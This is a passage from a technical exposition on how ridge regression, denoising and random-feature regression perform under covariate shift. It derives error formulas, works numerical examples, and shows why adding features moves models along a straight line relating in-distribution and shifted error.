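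| Penalty κ | In-distribution error | Shifted error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.33 |
| 0.06 | 0.53 | 1.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Very large | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A very large penalty makes the model predict zero for every input. This model has the same in-distribution error as least squares but less than half the shifted error. The points form two branches that meet at κ = 0.5, where both errors are lowest.

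That the two minima coincide is no accident. Patil and colleagues prove that for random coefficients of equal variance, the best penalty is the same for every covariate shift. A calculation for fixed training inputs explains why. Let S_j be the sum of the squared training inputs along axis j of the sample, and let K = nκ. Axis j then contributes

r_j · (K²β_j² + σ_ε²S_j)/(S_j + K)²

to the shifted error, where β_j is the true coefficient along that axis. This contribution is smallest at K = σ_ε²/β_j², whatever the values of r_j and S_j. If every β_j² has the same expected value, one penalty minimises all the terms at once, and the shift cannot change it.

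If the coefficients differ in size, the best penalty is a compromise between the axes. A shift can change this penalty because r_j affects how much weight each axis gets. Timmermans and Alvarez (2026), in *Optimal ridge regularization revisited*, derive the in-distribution version of the condition for the best penalty and show in a five-dimensional example that the best penalty depends on which axis carries the signal.

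In the random-coefficient case, models that all use their best penalty follow a single curve, even if they differ in n and σ_ε². By a formula of Patil and colleagues, the in-distribution error of such a model is the average of qλ/(λ + q), and its shifted error is the average of qr/(λ + q). Both errors increase with q and depend on nothing else about training, so tuned models have the same ranking on the original and shifted data. For p = 0, the relation between the two errors is not linear. The curve runs from the origin through (0.08, 0.18), (0.30, 0.54) and (0.60, 0.80) to (1, 1), and its slope falls from 2.33 to 0.43.

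For a fixed β*, the shift can even change how models rank. Patil and colleagues give an example with equal training variances, d = 1.5n and label noise of only 2% of the signal variance. After the shift, the variances range from about 1/3 to 3 with an average of 1, and β* is split equally between the directions with the largest and smallest variance. This makes g about 1.67 and k = 1. The best penalty is κ = 0.03 in distribution but negative after the shift. With fewer examples than dimensions, training shrinks the signal to a = n/d, or two thirds, even without a penalty. A negative penalty undoes part of this shrinkage but adds estimation noise, which is worthwhile when the shift amplifies the signal more than the noise. Reducing κ from 0.03 to 0 therefore raises the in-distribution error and lowers the shifted error.

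A similar trend appeared on images of handwritten digits when some digits were removed from the test data. The best penalty was 1.03 with all digits present, 0.00 without threes and fours, and −0.48 without twos, threes and fours.

Models can differ in when training stops as well as in their penalty. *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* (2025) gives error formulas under covariate shift for linear models at any point in training by stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights on a few examples at a time. The shifted covariance enters these formulas through several different averages too, so models stopped at different times would need a similar condition to fall on a common line.

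### Denoising and compressed sensing

LeJeune and colleagues also study models that reconstruct a whole signal. In denoising, the model estimates a signal x from y = x + z, where z is independent noise. The training signals vary in a subspace of dimension d_P with variance 1 in each direction, and the noise has variance v_P per coordinate. In the shifted data, the subspace has dimension d_Q and the noise has variance v_Q per coordinate. The trained model projects y onto the training subspace and multiplies the result by a = 1/(1 + v_P + κ). Its in-distribution squared error, divided by d_P, is (1 − a)² + a²v_P.

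Let m be the share of the shifted signal's variance that lies in the training subspace. The model loses the remaining share 1 − m completely. It shrinks the rest, which adds m(1 − a)² to the error, and lets through noise of size a²v_Q d_P/d_Q. Adding these terms and replacing (1 − a)² by the in-distribution error minus a²v_P gives Theorem 4:

shifted error = m · in-distribution error + (1 − m) + a²(v_Q d_P/d_Q − m v_P).

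When κ varies, only the last term keeps the relation from being linear, because a changes with κ. This term is small if both noise variances are small. For d_P = d_Q, m = 0.5 and noise variance 0.01 on both distributions, it never exceeds 0.005, while the in-distribution error ranges from 0.01 to 1.

When the noise variance is 1, so that the noise is as strong as the signal, the relation between the two errors is not monotonic. As the penalty decreases from a very large value to zero, the in-distribution error falls from 1 to 0.50, while the shifted error falls from 1 to 0.83 and then rises to 0.88. If the subspaces are perpendicular (m = 0), the shifted error rises throughout, from 1 to 1.25, because the model's predictions on shifted data contain noise and none of the signal.

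Theorem 4 assumes unlimited training data. *Double Descent and Overfitting under Noisy Inputs and Distribution Shift* (2023) analyses linear denoisers trained on finite samples and finds that plots of error against c = d/n have very similar shapes for different test distributions. The error can peak at intermediate sample sizes, including when the test signals lie outside the training subspace.

In compressed sensing, the model sees only M random weighted sums of the signal's d coordinates, plus noise, with M usually much smaller than d. Theorem 5 shows that the denoising relation still holds up to an error proportional to ε, for any ε below 1/d_P, with probability at least

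1 − 4d_P(d_P + d_Q)e^(−Mε²/8).

The dimension d does not appear in this bound, so the number of measurements needed depends on the subspaces and not on the size of the full signal. The bound is very conservative, though. For two ten-dimensional subspaces, ε = 0.05 and a probability of 95%, it requires about 31,000 measurements.

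## Random-feature regression under covariate shift: the error formula

Random-feature regression can show how error changes as a model gets larger, because the number of features N can change while the inputs and the number of examples stay the same. In linear regression, the number of trained weights always equals the input dimension, so the model's size cannot change unless the inputs do. Tripuraneni and colleagues calculate the exact error of random-feature regression under covariate shift in the proportional limit. The score is again squared error on ordinary axes.

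### The model

The inputs, labels and error are defined as they were for least squares. Along each axis of the training covariance, the inputs have variance λ in training and r after the shift. The shifted covariance can have different axes, because it affects the error only through the variances r.

The coefficients of β* are independent normal variables with variance 1/d, so the signal β*ᵀx has variance equal to the average of λ. We call this average the input scale of the training data, and the average of r the input scale of the shifted data. Both scales are 1 until the discussion of unequal scales.

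Each feature has the form f(wᵀx/√d), where f is the activation function, for example ReLU, and w is a vector of d independent standard normal numbers, drawn separately for each feature and then held fixed.

### A nonlinear feature as a linear one plus noise

The nonlinear function f makes an exact calculation look hopeless, but in high dimensions its effect is simple. For ReLU, write u for wᵀx/√d and split the feature into two parts:

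max(0, u) = u/2 + |u|/2.

The first part is linear in the input. The second is uncorrelated with the first because u is symmetric around zero. Apart from its mean, which does not affect the error in the limit, the second part behaves like fresh noise.

In 10,000 dimensions, two features of the same input, with weight vectors w and w̃, have values of u whose correlation is typically about 0.01. The correlation between their values of |u| is roughly the square of that, or 0.0001, because |u| ignores signs and a weak linear dependence affects it only at second order. The same holds for one feature evaluated on two inputs. The correlations between the linear parts are also small, but their effects add up over thousands of features and examples because the linear parts all depend on the same d coordinates, while the effects of the |u| parts don't add up this way.

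For a general activation function, the linear part is the best straight-line fit to f(u) when u is normal with variance equal to the input scale. The constant ω compares the remainder with this fit:

ω = variance of the remainder / (slope of the fit)².

For ReLU at unit scale, the slope is 1/2. Subtracting the linear part u/2 leaves |u|/2, which has variance (1 − 2/π)/4 because the variance of |u| is 1 − 2/π. Dividing by the squared slope, 1/4, gives ω = 1 − 2/π, or about 0.363. A linear activation has ω = 0, and f(u) = u·exp(−u²) has ω = 1.41. For f(u) = |u|, the slope is zero, so the features cannot learn a linear target.

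ω acts like a ridge penalty for the following reason. With very many features, the predictions depend on the inputs only through the average product of the features of two inputs. If the two inputs are different, the remainders average out and only the linear parts contribute. If an example is paired with itself, the remainder adds a constant. Ridge regression adds its penalty constant in exactly the same place. So a random-feature model with infinitely many features has the same error as linear ridge regression with the penalty

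γ/(slope)² + ω,

where γ is the penalty constant in the units of Tripuraneni and colleagues. For ReLU this is 4γ + 0.363, so setting γ to zero does not remove the regularisation. The best total penalty in this case equals the noise variance σ_ε², whatever the shift. If σ_ε² is below 0.363, the best γ is negative.

### Why only the linear part of the target matters

The target in this model is linear, although the random-feature model is nonlinear. When n grows in proportion to d, random features can learn only the linear part of any target, a result Tripuraneni and colleagues take from earlier work. It is plausible because a general quadratic function with d = 500 has about 125,000 second-order coefficients, which 1,000 examples cannot determine.

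The part of a nonlinear target that its best linear approximation doesn't capture acts as extra label noise. Suppose the label is (β*ᵀx)³ and β*ᵀx has variance 1. The best linear approximation is 3β*ᵀx, which accounts for 9 of the label's variance of 15, and the remaining 6 acts as noise. Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington note in their earlier paper on the equal-scale case, *Overparameterization Improves Robustness to Covariate Shift in High Dimensions*, that the replacement used for the features also works for nonlinear targets and requires only a few more constants.

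The best linear approximation to the cubic depends on the input scale. If the shifted inputs had twice the variance, it would be 6β*ᵀx, and the model would have learned the wrong slope. The theorem also covers only models with fixed features, not networks that adapt their features to the task.

### One equation and three terms

Theorem 5.1 of Tripuraneni and colleagues gives the limiting values of the bias, the variance and their sum, the total error, for any ridge penalty. The bias is the squared error of the prediction averaged over training sets, label noise and random features. The variance measures how far individual models' predictions scatter around that average. Statisticians often average only over the label noise, which would move part of this variance into the bias.

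After replacing each feature by a linear part plus noise, the proof writes the error as a combination of traces of products and inverses of random matrices. Random matrix theory turns these traces into a system of equations, and the whole system can be reduced to one equation for one unknown number. In the ridgeless limit with N > n, this equation is

q = c · (ω + average of qλ/(λ + q)),

where c = d/n and the average runs over the axes. (Tripuraneni and colleagues solve for x = c/q.) The number q is an effective penalty, as in the earlier formulas for ridge regression. On average over training sets and features, the model learns the share λ/(λ + q) of the true coefficient along an axis, so it learns axes with λ far above q almost fully and those with λ far below q hardly at all.

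The equation has exactly one positive solution. At q = 0 the right side exceeds the left by cω. Their difference is concave in q and eventually becomes negative, so it crosses zero once. Fixed-point iteration finds the solution. A positive ridge penalty adds a term to the equation, but the solution is still unique.

Four averages then determine the error. Two describe the training distribution:

- T is the average of qλ/(λ + q).
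- B is the average of λ · (q/(λ + q))².

T′ and B′ are the same averages after the shift, with r in place of λ in the numerator:

- T′ is the average of qr/(λ + q).
- B′ is the average of r · (q/(λ + q))².

For equal input scales and N > n, the ridgeless formula of Tripuraneni and colleagues (their Corollary 5.1) is equivalent to

shifted error = B′ + (σ_ε² + B)/(ω + B) · (T′ − B′) + n/(N − n) · (σ_ε² + T)/(ω + T) · (ω + T′).

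The first term is the bias, which sums the square of the unlearned part of each coefficient, weighted by how much the shifted inputs vary along that axis. The second term is the variance that remains with infinitely many features, which comes from the random choice of training examples and their label noise. The third term is the variance added by using a finite number N of random features. It grows without limit as N falls towards n. Only this term contains N, which is why adding features moves a model along a straight line.

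Setting r = λ turns T′ into T and B′ into B, which gives the in-distribution error. If f is linear and N is infinite, the formula reduces to the least-squares result for c < 1, with the average of r/λ as the slope.

### A worked example

In one of Tripuraneni and colleagues' examples, the training data has four variances, each on a quarter of the axes, and each shift reassigns these variances among the axes. The table shows two of the shifts, labeled X and Y, with all variances multiplied by 4 so that they average 1. It also shows the learned share of each coefficient for ReLU features with c = 0.5.

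| Training variance λ | 2.40 | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned share λ/(λ + q) | 90% | 78% | 64% | 37% |
| Variance r under shift X | 0.16 | 0.48 | 2.40 | 0.96 |
| Variance r under shift Y | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.48 | 2.40 |
| r/λ under shift X | 0.07 | 0.50 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| r/λ under shift Y | 0.40 | 0.17 | 1.00 | 15.00 |

Starting from q = 1, repeated insertion gives 0.389, 0.299, 0.280 and 0.275, and settles at 0.273. With label noise of variance 0.01 and N = 2n (for instance d = 500, n = 1,000 and N = 2,000), the three terms are:

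| Part of the error | No shift | Shift X | Shift Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Variance left with infinitely many features | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Extra variance from finitely many features | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.58 |

Predicting zero for every input would give an error of 1 in each column. Both shifts raise the error mainly through the bias, because they increase the variance of inputs along axes whose coefficients the model has only partly learned.

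### Harder and easier shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues define an order on shifts to predict from λ and r alone, without solving for q, whether a shift will raise the error. Compared with no shift, a shift is hard if r/λ never rises as λ rises and the total variance does not shrink. It is easy if r/λ never falls as λ rises and the total variance does not grow. Given two shifts of the same training distribution, the first is easier if the ratio of its r to the second's r never falls as λ rises and its total variance is no larger than the second's. Where several axes share the same λ, the comparison uses the mean of their r.

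A harder shift gives relatively more weight to the axes with the smallest λ, where the unlearned share q/(λ + q) is largest. So at equal scale, a harder shift has a larger T′ and B′ for every q. The proof uses the Harris inequality, which implies that if one quantity rises with λ and another falls, the average of their product is at most the product of their averages.

Corollary 5.3 applies this to the error. For shifts of equal input scale, a harder shift never has a smaller bias, and it never has a smaller total error if

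σ_ε² ≤ ω.

The ridgeless formula shows where this condition comes from. The factor (σ_ε² + B)/(ω + B) is at most 1 exactly when σ_ε² ≤ ω. The first two terms are then a weighted average of B′ and T′, and the third term also increases with T′, so the total must rise when B′ and T′ both do. If the noise is larger, B′ has a negative weight and this argument fails. The corollary holds for any ridge penalty and any number of features. For ReLU, the condition allows label noise of up to 36% of the signal variance.

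### Shifts that have no rank

In the worked example, r/λ under shift X rises steadily from 0.07 to 6 as λ falls, so X is harder than no shift and must raise the error of every model the corollary covers. Under shift Y, the ratio first falls from 0.40 to 0.17 and then rises to 15, so Y is neither hard nor easy. X and Y can't be ranked against each other either, because the r of X divided by the r of Y rises from 0.17 to 3 and 5, then drops to 0.4 as λ falls.

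Their order depends on the model. The table gives the ridgeless errors for three model sizes, using the separate formula in Corollary 5.1 when N is below n.

| N/n | No shift | Shift X | Shift Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| 2 | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Infinite | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Shift X is worse for the small model, and shift Y is worse for the larger ones. The small model (N = 0.1n) has an effective penalty q of 5.7 and has learned 30% of the coefficient on the axes with the most training variance and at most 14% elsewhere. Shift X removes almost all the variation along those best-learned axes, whereas Y keeps a good part of it. The larger models have learned three of the four groups of axes fairly well but are weakest on the group with λ = 0.16, where Y puts the largest variance. Tripuraneni and colleagues find a similar reversal with a fixed ridge penalty, and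 another when they change the activation function instead of the model size.

Most shifts cannot be ranked this way. There are 23 ways to reassign the four variances to the four groups of axes, not counting the original assignment. Only three of these can be ranked against no shift, and all three are hard. The ranking requires that a shift help on every axis or hurt on every axis, which becomes less likely with more distinct variances.

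The theory still gives bounds for the other shifts. Proposition 7.1 replaces r/λ by the nearest steadily falling function below it and the nearest steadily rising function above it, and compares the shift with those. If σ_ε² ≤ ω, the error under shift Y is between 0.86 and 15 times the in-distribution error for every model size and penalty. The lower bound is informative because it means Y can reduce the error by at most 14%. The upper bound is nearly useless because the actual factor in the table ranges from 1.3 to about 4.

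### When large label noise reverses the order

Tripuraneni and colleagues show that the noise condition cannot simply be dropped. They use a version of the two-group family from linear regression, with a fifth of the axes at λ = 4 and the rest at λ = 1/4. There are four times as many dimensions as examples, and 16 times as many ReLU features as examples. The hard shift has r proportional to 1/λ² and the easy shift has r proportional to λ². In the ridgeless limit, the formula gives:

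| Label noise variance | Error under the hard shift | Error under the easy shift |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 1.65 | 2.00 |

With so few examples, q is about 3.75, and the model fits much of the noise through the high-variance axes. The easy shift puts nearly all its variance on these axes, which lowers the error when the model has learned mostly signal there and raises it when the model has learned mostly noise.

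The condition is sufficient but far from necessary here, since the two errors become equal only at a noise variance of about 2.5, nearly seven times ω. Poor regularisation also contributes to the failure. When Tripuraneni and colleagues chose the best penalty for each shift, the easier shifts again had the lower error at both noise levels. They prove this for infinitely many features and observe it numerically for finite N.

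### Unequal input scales

Many training pipelines standardise their inputs, and Tripuraneni and colleagues give this as a reason to assume equal scales. Their general formula does not require it. If the scales differ, the activation function has a different straight-line fit on the shifted data, which changes the formula in two ways. The last factor, ω + T′, contains the ω of the shifted scale. And a new constant appears,

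ξ = slope of the fit at the shifted scale / slope at the training scale.

The variance is multiplied by ξ², and the bias becomes the average of

r · (1 − ξλ/(λ + q))².

ReLU has a slope of 1/2 at every scale, so ξ = 1, and its ω is proportional to the scale. Doubling every shifted variance therefore doubles the shifted error. This proportionality holds for ReLU features at any model size, because multiplying an input by a positive number multiplies every feature, the prediction and the target by that number. Tripuraneni and colleagues, however, describe it as unique to linear regression. ReLU also automatically satisfies their extra conditions for ranking shifts of unequal scale.

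For other activation functions, the fitted slope can change with the input scale. The function f(u) = u·exp(−u²) rises near zero and falls back for large inputs, so its slope is 0.19 at scale 1 and 0.54 at scale 0.25. Suppose a model is trained at scale 1 and tested on shifted inputs at scale 0.25. Its last-layer weights are large to make up for the small slope during training. On the shifted inputs the slope is 2.83 times as large, so ξ = 2.83 and the linear part of the predictions is too large by the same factor. Even a model that had learned the target perfectly would have a shifted bias of (2.83 − 1)² = 3.3 times the error of always predicting zero.

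A model that has learned less can then do better. The coefficient along an axis is right on average when ξλ/(λ + q) = 1, or q = λ(ξ − 1). This value differs from axis to axis, so no single q suits all of them, and as q falls the bias can go down and up several times. Adding features lowers q or leaves it unchanged. In an example with this activation function and a fixed penalty, Tripuraneni and colleagues found that the bias and the total error rose again as they added features, even with N above n. The rise disappeared when they chose the best penalty for the shifted data at each number of features, but some easier shifts still had larger errors than harder ones.

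If ξ is below 1, the model underestimates every coefficient instead, and the bias never increases with N.

### Simulations and later formulas

All these results describe infinitely large systems. Tripuraneni and colleagues compared them with simulations at d = 512 and n = 1,024, using ReLU features, label noise of variance 0.1 and a small ridge penalty. The simulated bias, variance and total error agree well with the predicted curves, both as the number of features changes and as the shift gets harder. They also report simulations at d = 256 and d = 4,096. The simulated data satisfy the theorem's assumptions, with normal inputs and a linear target. The agreement therefore shows that a few hundred dimensions are close enough to the limit, but it provides no evidence about real data.

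Later papers extend the formula, mostly in one direction each. An appendix of *Two-Point Deterministic Equivalence for Stochastic Gradient Dynamics in Linear Models* derives the shifted error of random-feature models trained by gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, but only for linear features. *Dimension-free deterministic equivalents and scaling laws for random feature regression* (2024) replaces the infinite limit with finite-size approximations that have explicit error bounds. It also recovers earlier results for n and N growing as a power of d, where the restriction to linear targets no longer applies. Its theorem covers test error without a shift.

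Two other extensions return to linear ridge regression. *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples* (2024) allows the training examples to depend on one another, as successive measurements do, and allows the test point to come from a distribution with a different covariance. Patil and colleagues' formula also allows β* and the noise level to change between training and test.

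*Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), which studies random-feature models for financial forecasting, counts only two earlier analyses of random-feature ridge regression on shifted data. With infinitely many features, the model becomes kernel ridge regression, which Canatar and colleagues analyze separately. The forecasting paper argues that a change in the relation between inputs and labels matters at least as much as covariate shift. In socioeconomic or transport data, for example, a variable missing from the table can change and alter the label for a given input. Theorem 5.1 excludes such changes by assuming that β* is the same before and after the shift.

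## How adding random features moves a model along a line

In the ridgeless error formula for N above n, the number of random features appears only in the factor n/(N − n). The effective penalty q solves q = c · (ω + T), an equation without N, and q determines the four averages T, B, T′ and B′. So if we hold everything else fixed and change only N, the two errors take the form

in-distribution error = A + C · n/(N − n)

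shifted error = A′ + C′ · n/(N − n).

A and A′ are the errors with infinitely many features. The other two constants are

C = σ_ε² + T and C′ = (σ_ε² + T) · (ω + T′)/(ω + T).

Solving the first equation for n/(N − n) and inserting the result into the second gives

shifted error = A′ + (C′/C) · (in-distribution error − A).

This is a straight line on ordinary axes, and its slope is

C′/C = (ω + T′)/(ω + T).

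Tripuraneni and colleagues state the result as Proposition 5.6. T is the average of qλ/(λ + q), and T′ is the average of qr/(λ + q). The slope therefore depends on the two covariances, on ω and, through q, on c = d/n.

The proposition covers any two test distributions that share a training distribution, so the errors under two different shifts also lie on a line. It also allows unequal input scales, in which case the slope contains the factor ξ² and the numerator uses the ω of the shifted scale. Since the slope is never negative, adding features beyond n cannot raise the shifted error in the ridgeless limit. The rise that Tripuraneni and colleagues found for f(u) = u·exp(−u²) therefore requires both a ridge penalty and unequal scales.

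### Where the slope comes from

We can explain the form of the formula's last term with a short calculation. For a fixed training set and test input, we replace each random feature by its linear part plus noise, as in the proof of the error formula. Each feature's values on the n training inputs and the test input are then jointly normal, so its test value is a weighted sum of its training values plus an independent remainder with variance v. The weights are the same for every feature.

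A ridgeless model with N above n fits the training labels exactly. The weighted sums therefore contribute the same weighted sum of the training labels to the prediction, whichever features were drawn. This is the prediction of the model with infinitely many features. The remainders add a random error with mean zero and variance

v · yᵀK⁻¹y/(N − n − 1),

where y is the vector of training labels and K is the covariance matrix of one feature's values on the training inputs. The factor next to v is the average squared length of the trained weight vector. It shrinks as N grows because the model can fit the same labels with smaller weights.

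Only v depends on the test input. The slope is the average of v over the shifted distribution divided by its average over the training distribution, and it becomes (ω + T′)/(ω + T) in the proportional limit. It measures how badly the training inputs predict the features of a shifted input, compared with those of a new input from the training distribution. The ω in both averages comes from the nonlinear part of the feature, which other inputs cannot predict. T and T′ come from the directions that the training inputs cover poorly.

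v does not depend on the labels. If the shift also changed β*, the infinite-feature model's shifted error would change, but the variance from the remainders would stay the same, so the line would move up or down without changing slope.

### Hard and easy shifts

At equal input scale, T′ is at least T for a hard shift, so the slope is at least 1. For an easy shift, T′ is at most T, so the slope is at most 1. These bounds on the slope hold for any amount of label noise, unlike the ranking of total errors.

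A shift doesn't have to be rankable to give a line. In the earlier example with four variances, the hard shift X gives an exact line of slope 1.40, and the unrankable shift Y gives one of slope 1.50. Plotting the error under Y against the error under X gives a line of slope 1.07.

When the scales are unequal, a harder shift guarantees a slope of at least 1 only if the features meet two conditions. The variance of their linear part must not shrink from the easier shift to the harder one, and their total variance must grow by at least the same factor as the variance of the linear part.

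### A worked example

The two-group example from linear regression has λ = 3 on a quarter of the axes, λ = 1/3 on the rest, and r proportional to λ^p. With ReLU features, c = 0.5 and label noise of variance 0.01, solving the equation for q gives q = 0.268, or x ≈ 1.86 in the notation of Tripuraneni and colleagues. The model leaves 8% of the coefficient unlearned on the high-variance axes and 45% on the others.

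This gives T = 0.173. For p = 0, where the shifted variances are all equal, T′ = 0.355 and the slope is 0.718/0.536 = 1.34. For the easy shift p = 2, T′ = 0.095 and the slope is 0.85. The two lines are

- p = 0: shifted error = 1.34 · in-distribution error + 0.085
- p = 2: shifted error = 0.85 · in-distribution error − 0.036

| N/n | In-distribution error | Shifted error, p = 0 | Shifted error, p = 2 |
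|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 0.805 | 1.163 | 0.652 |
| 2 | 0.256 | 0.427 | 0.183 |
| 5 | 0.119 | 0.244 | 0.065 |
| Infinite | 0.073 | 0.182 | 0.026 |

Each line ends at the errors the model reaches with infinitely many features, which are (0.073, 0.182) under p = 0. Lowering the errors further would require changing something other than N. Models approach the end point quickly at first, since going from N = 2n to N = 5n covers three quarters of the remaining distance.

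The slopes are closer to 1 than in least squares, where the same shifts gave 2.33 and 0.43. T′ is an average of the unlearned shares weighted by r, so for any shift of equal scale it lies between the smallest and largest of those shares. In this example, that limits the slope to between 0.83 and 1.51, while the least-squares slope could be anywhere between 1/3 and 3.

Tripuraneni and colleagues plot the same two-group model for a hard shift with p = −0.5 and an easy one with p = 1.5, together with simulations at d = 512. The formula gives slopes of 1.44 and 0.90, respectively. They set this plot beside one of ImageNet accuracies, which also has one slope above 1 and one below.

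### A smaller gap, but no effective robustness

For p = 0, the difference between shifted and in-distribution error falls from 0.171 at N = 2n to 0.125 at N = 5n and 0.109 with infinitely many features. Proposition 5.5 shows that this happens for every hard shift of equal scale. The gap is

(A′ − A) + (C′ − C) · n/(N − n),

and C′ − C has the same sign as T′ − T, which is not negative for a hard shift. So the gap never grows as N increases beyond n. The same argument applies to the gap between a harder and an easier shift.

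Tripuraneni and colleagues describe this as enhanced robustness from overparameterization. However, the wider models gain no effective robustness. They all lie on the line, so we can predict their shifted errors from their in-distribution errors without knowing N. Effective robustness normally refers to accuracy, but we can measure the distance from a squared-error line in the same way.

Adding features narrows the gap between the two errors but raises their ratio. The shifted error is 1.67 times the in-distribution error at N = 2n, 2.05 times at N = 5n and 2.50 times with infinitely many features. On a line, this ratio equals the slope plus a second term, the intercept divided by the in-distribution error. When the intercept is positive, that term grows as the in-distribution error falls.

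For hard shifts with label noise of variance at most ω, the intercept is never negative. This follows from the noise condition and the inequality behind the ranking of shifts, which also implies that a hard shift multiplies B by at least as large a factor as it does T, and T by at least as large a factor as it does ω + T. In that setting, adding features therefore reduces the absolute gap between shifted and in-distribution error but never reduces the relative gap. Which gap better measures robustness depends on the application. The absolute gap matters if the harm from a mistake is proportional to squared error.

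### Sample size changes the line

The slope depends on the number of training examples through q. The next table varies only c = d/n, with the noise variance fixed at 0.01 and the shift at p = 0. To compare the lines at one point, it also gives the shifted error on each line for the model with an in-distribution error of 0.30.

| c = d/n | Slope | Intercept | N/n for an in-distribution error of 0.30 | Shifted error of that model |
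|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.12 | 0.007 | 1.16 | 0.34 |
| 0.5 | 1.34 | 0.085 | 1.81 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 1.36 | 0.149 | 3.71 | 0.56 |

The three models in the last column perform equally well on the training distribution, but the one with the most data performs much better after the shift. Most of that model's error comes from having few features per example, while the model with c = 1 has many features but has learned the low-variance axes poorly. The shift to p = 0 increases the error from poor learning on those axes and has less effect on the variance from the random features.

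As data become scarcer, the slope rises and then falls back toward 1. With very many examples, the model learns nearly everything, so T and T′ are both small compared with ω and the slope is close to 1. With very few, it learns almost nothing, so T and T′ both approach 1, and so does the slope. For c = 10, the slope is 1.07.

In the random-feature model, each sample size has its own line, whereas the networks that Miller and colleagues trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 all fell on the same line.

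The comparison is not direct, because Miller and colleagues measured accuracy. But the model gives a similar answer for accuracy if we use the sign of the prediction as a class label and assume that the prediction and β*ᵀx are jointly normal. On the training distribution, their covariance is 1 − T and the prediction has variance 1 − 2T + E, where E is the squared error. By the arccosine formula for regularised classifiers, the classification error e then satisfies

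tan²(πe) = (E − T²)/(1 − T)².

After the shift, the same equation holds with T′ and the shifted squared error. For c = 0.1, 0.5 and 1, models with 85.0% in-distribution accuracy have shifted accuracies of 83.6%, 79.4% and 77.6%. So the disagreement with the experiment doesn't come only from the choice of score. It could still come from the size of the shift, since the lines for different sample sizes move closer together as the shift gets milder and coincide when there is no shift. It could also arise because the networks learn their features from the data, while the model excludes feature learning.

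### The activation function and label noise

ω appears in both the numerator and the denominator of the slope, so a more nonlinear activation function tends to bring the slope closer to 1. It also raises q, which works against this to some extent. For p = 0 and c = 0.5, the slopes are:

| Activation | ω | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear | close to 0 | 1.67 |
| Mildly nonlinear | 0.1 | 1.51 |
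| ReLU | 0.363 | 1.34 |
| u·exp(−u²) | 1.41 | 1.14 |

The first value is the limit 1 − c + c · (average of r/λ), which holds for c below 1. It is smaller than the least-squares slope of 2.33 because the least-squares line connects models with different sample sizes or noise levels, while this line connects models with different numbers of features. Even an almost linear activation function adds variance when N is finite and the model must fit noisy labels exactly.

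Label noise does not affect the slope, because C and C′ both contain the factor σ_ε² + T, but it does change the intercept. In the ReLU example, increasing the noise variance from 0.01 to 1 raises the intercept from 0.085 to 0.193.

If we instead keep N = 2n and change only the noise level, the errors again follow a straight line, but its slope is 1.42. With infinitely many features, that slope would be 1.73. Changing N and changing the noise therefore move a model in different directions on the plot, so models that differ in both do not all lie on one line.

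### Fewer features than examples

When N is below n, the equation for the effective penalty becomes

q = (d/N) · (ω + T).

Now q depends on N, and so do all four averages. Adding features reduces the bias as well as changing the variance, and the argument for a line no longer works. For the same ReLU example with p = 0, the formula for small models gives:

| N/n | In-distribution error | Shifted error | Shifted error predicted by the line for N above n |
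|---|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 1.10 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.64 | 1.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.35 | 1.31 |

A model with almost no features predicts nearly zero for every input, so both errors are 1. The first features lower the in-distribution error and raise the shifted error. At N = 0.1n, the model has learned 36% of the coefficient on the high-variance axes and only 6% on the others. The shift to p = 0 removes two thirds of the variance on the better-learned axes, and the remaining benefit is smaller than the error added by variance from the random features and training examples.

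Both errors are lower at N = 0.5n than at N = 0.25n, but they rise again and grow without limit as N approaches n. The points with N < n thus form a loop that crosses the line for larger models. Tripuraneni and colleagues find the same strong curvature for p = −0.5. They point out that very small models behave almost like chance predictors, whose errors are similar on both distributions, and that real classifiers with low accuracy also depart from the linear trend.

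The linear relation fails when N is below n, which limits what the theorem can explain. Models with N/n between 0.25 and 0.5 have in-distribution errors well within the range covered by the models on the line, yet one of them has a shifted error about 0.12 above the line. A plot with both small and large models would show two branches.

### A nonzero ridge penalty

With a ridge penalty, q depends on N even when N exceeds n, because the penalty has a stronger effect on models with fewer features. The relation between the errors is then a curve. Lee, Moniri and colleagues (2023), in *Demystifying Disagreement-on-the-Line in High Dimensions*, use the same random-feature model and bound the distance of a penalised model from the ridgeless line. Let γ be the penalty constant and s = √(γd/N). Their Corollary 4.4 states that, for N above n, the vertical distance is at most

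M · (γ + (1 + γ)(s + s²)) / (1 − n/N + s)²,

where M depends on c, the covariances, the noise and the activation function, but not on N or γ.

For a fixed N/n above 1, the bound goes to zero in proportion to √γ as the penalty γ shrinks. As N grows at a fixed penalty, the bound approaches Mγ instead of zero, because a penalty also changes the error of a model with infinitely many features. At N = n, the bound grows without limit as γ shrinks, so it is of little use for models near that point. The corollary also gives no value for M, so the size of the deviations has to be computed from the full error formula.

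Tripuraneni and colleagues calculated them for p = −0.5. For each penalty, they drew a straight line through two models, one with N barely above n and one with N far larger than n, and measured how far the models in between were from it. The deviations were so small that they needed a separate plot.

But a nearly straight curve is not necessarily close to the ridgeless line. For p = 0 and a penalty constant of 0.05, their Theorem 5.1 gives:

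| N/n | In-distribution error | Shifted error | Ridgeless line at the same in-distribution error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.310 | 0.565 | 0.500 |
| 2 | 0.199 | 0.396 | 0.352 |
| Infinite | 0.103 | 0.253 | 0.223 |

The model with N = 2n is within 0.003 of the straight line through the other two. That line has a slope of 1.50, compared with 1.34 for the unpenalised line, and all three models lie above the unpenalised line. At N = 2n, the penalty lowers the in-distribution error from 0.256 to 0.199 and the shifted error from 0.427 to 0.396. An unpenalised model with about 2.45 features per example would have the same in-distribution error but a shifted error of 0.352.

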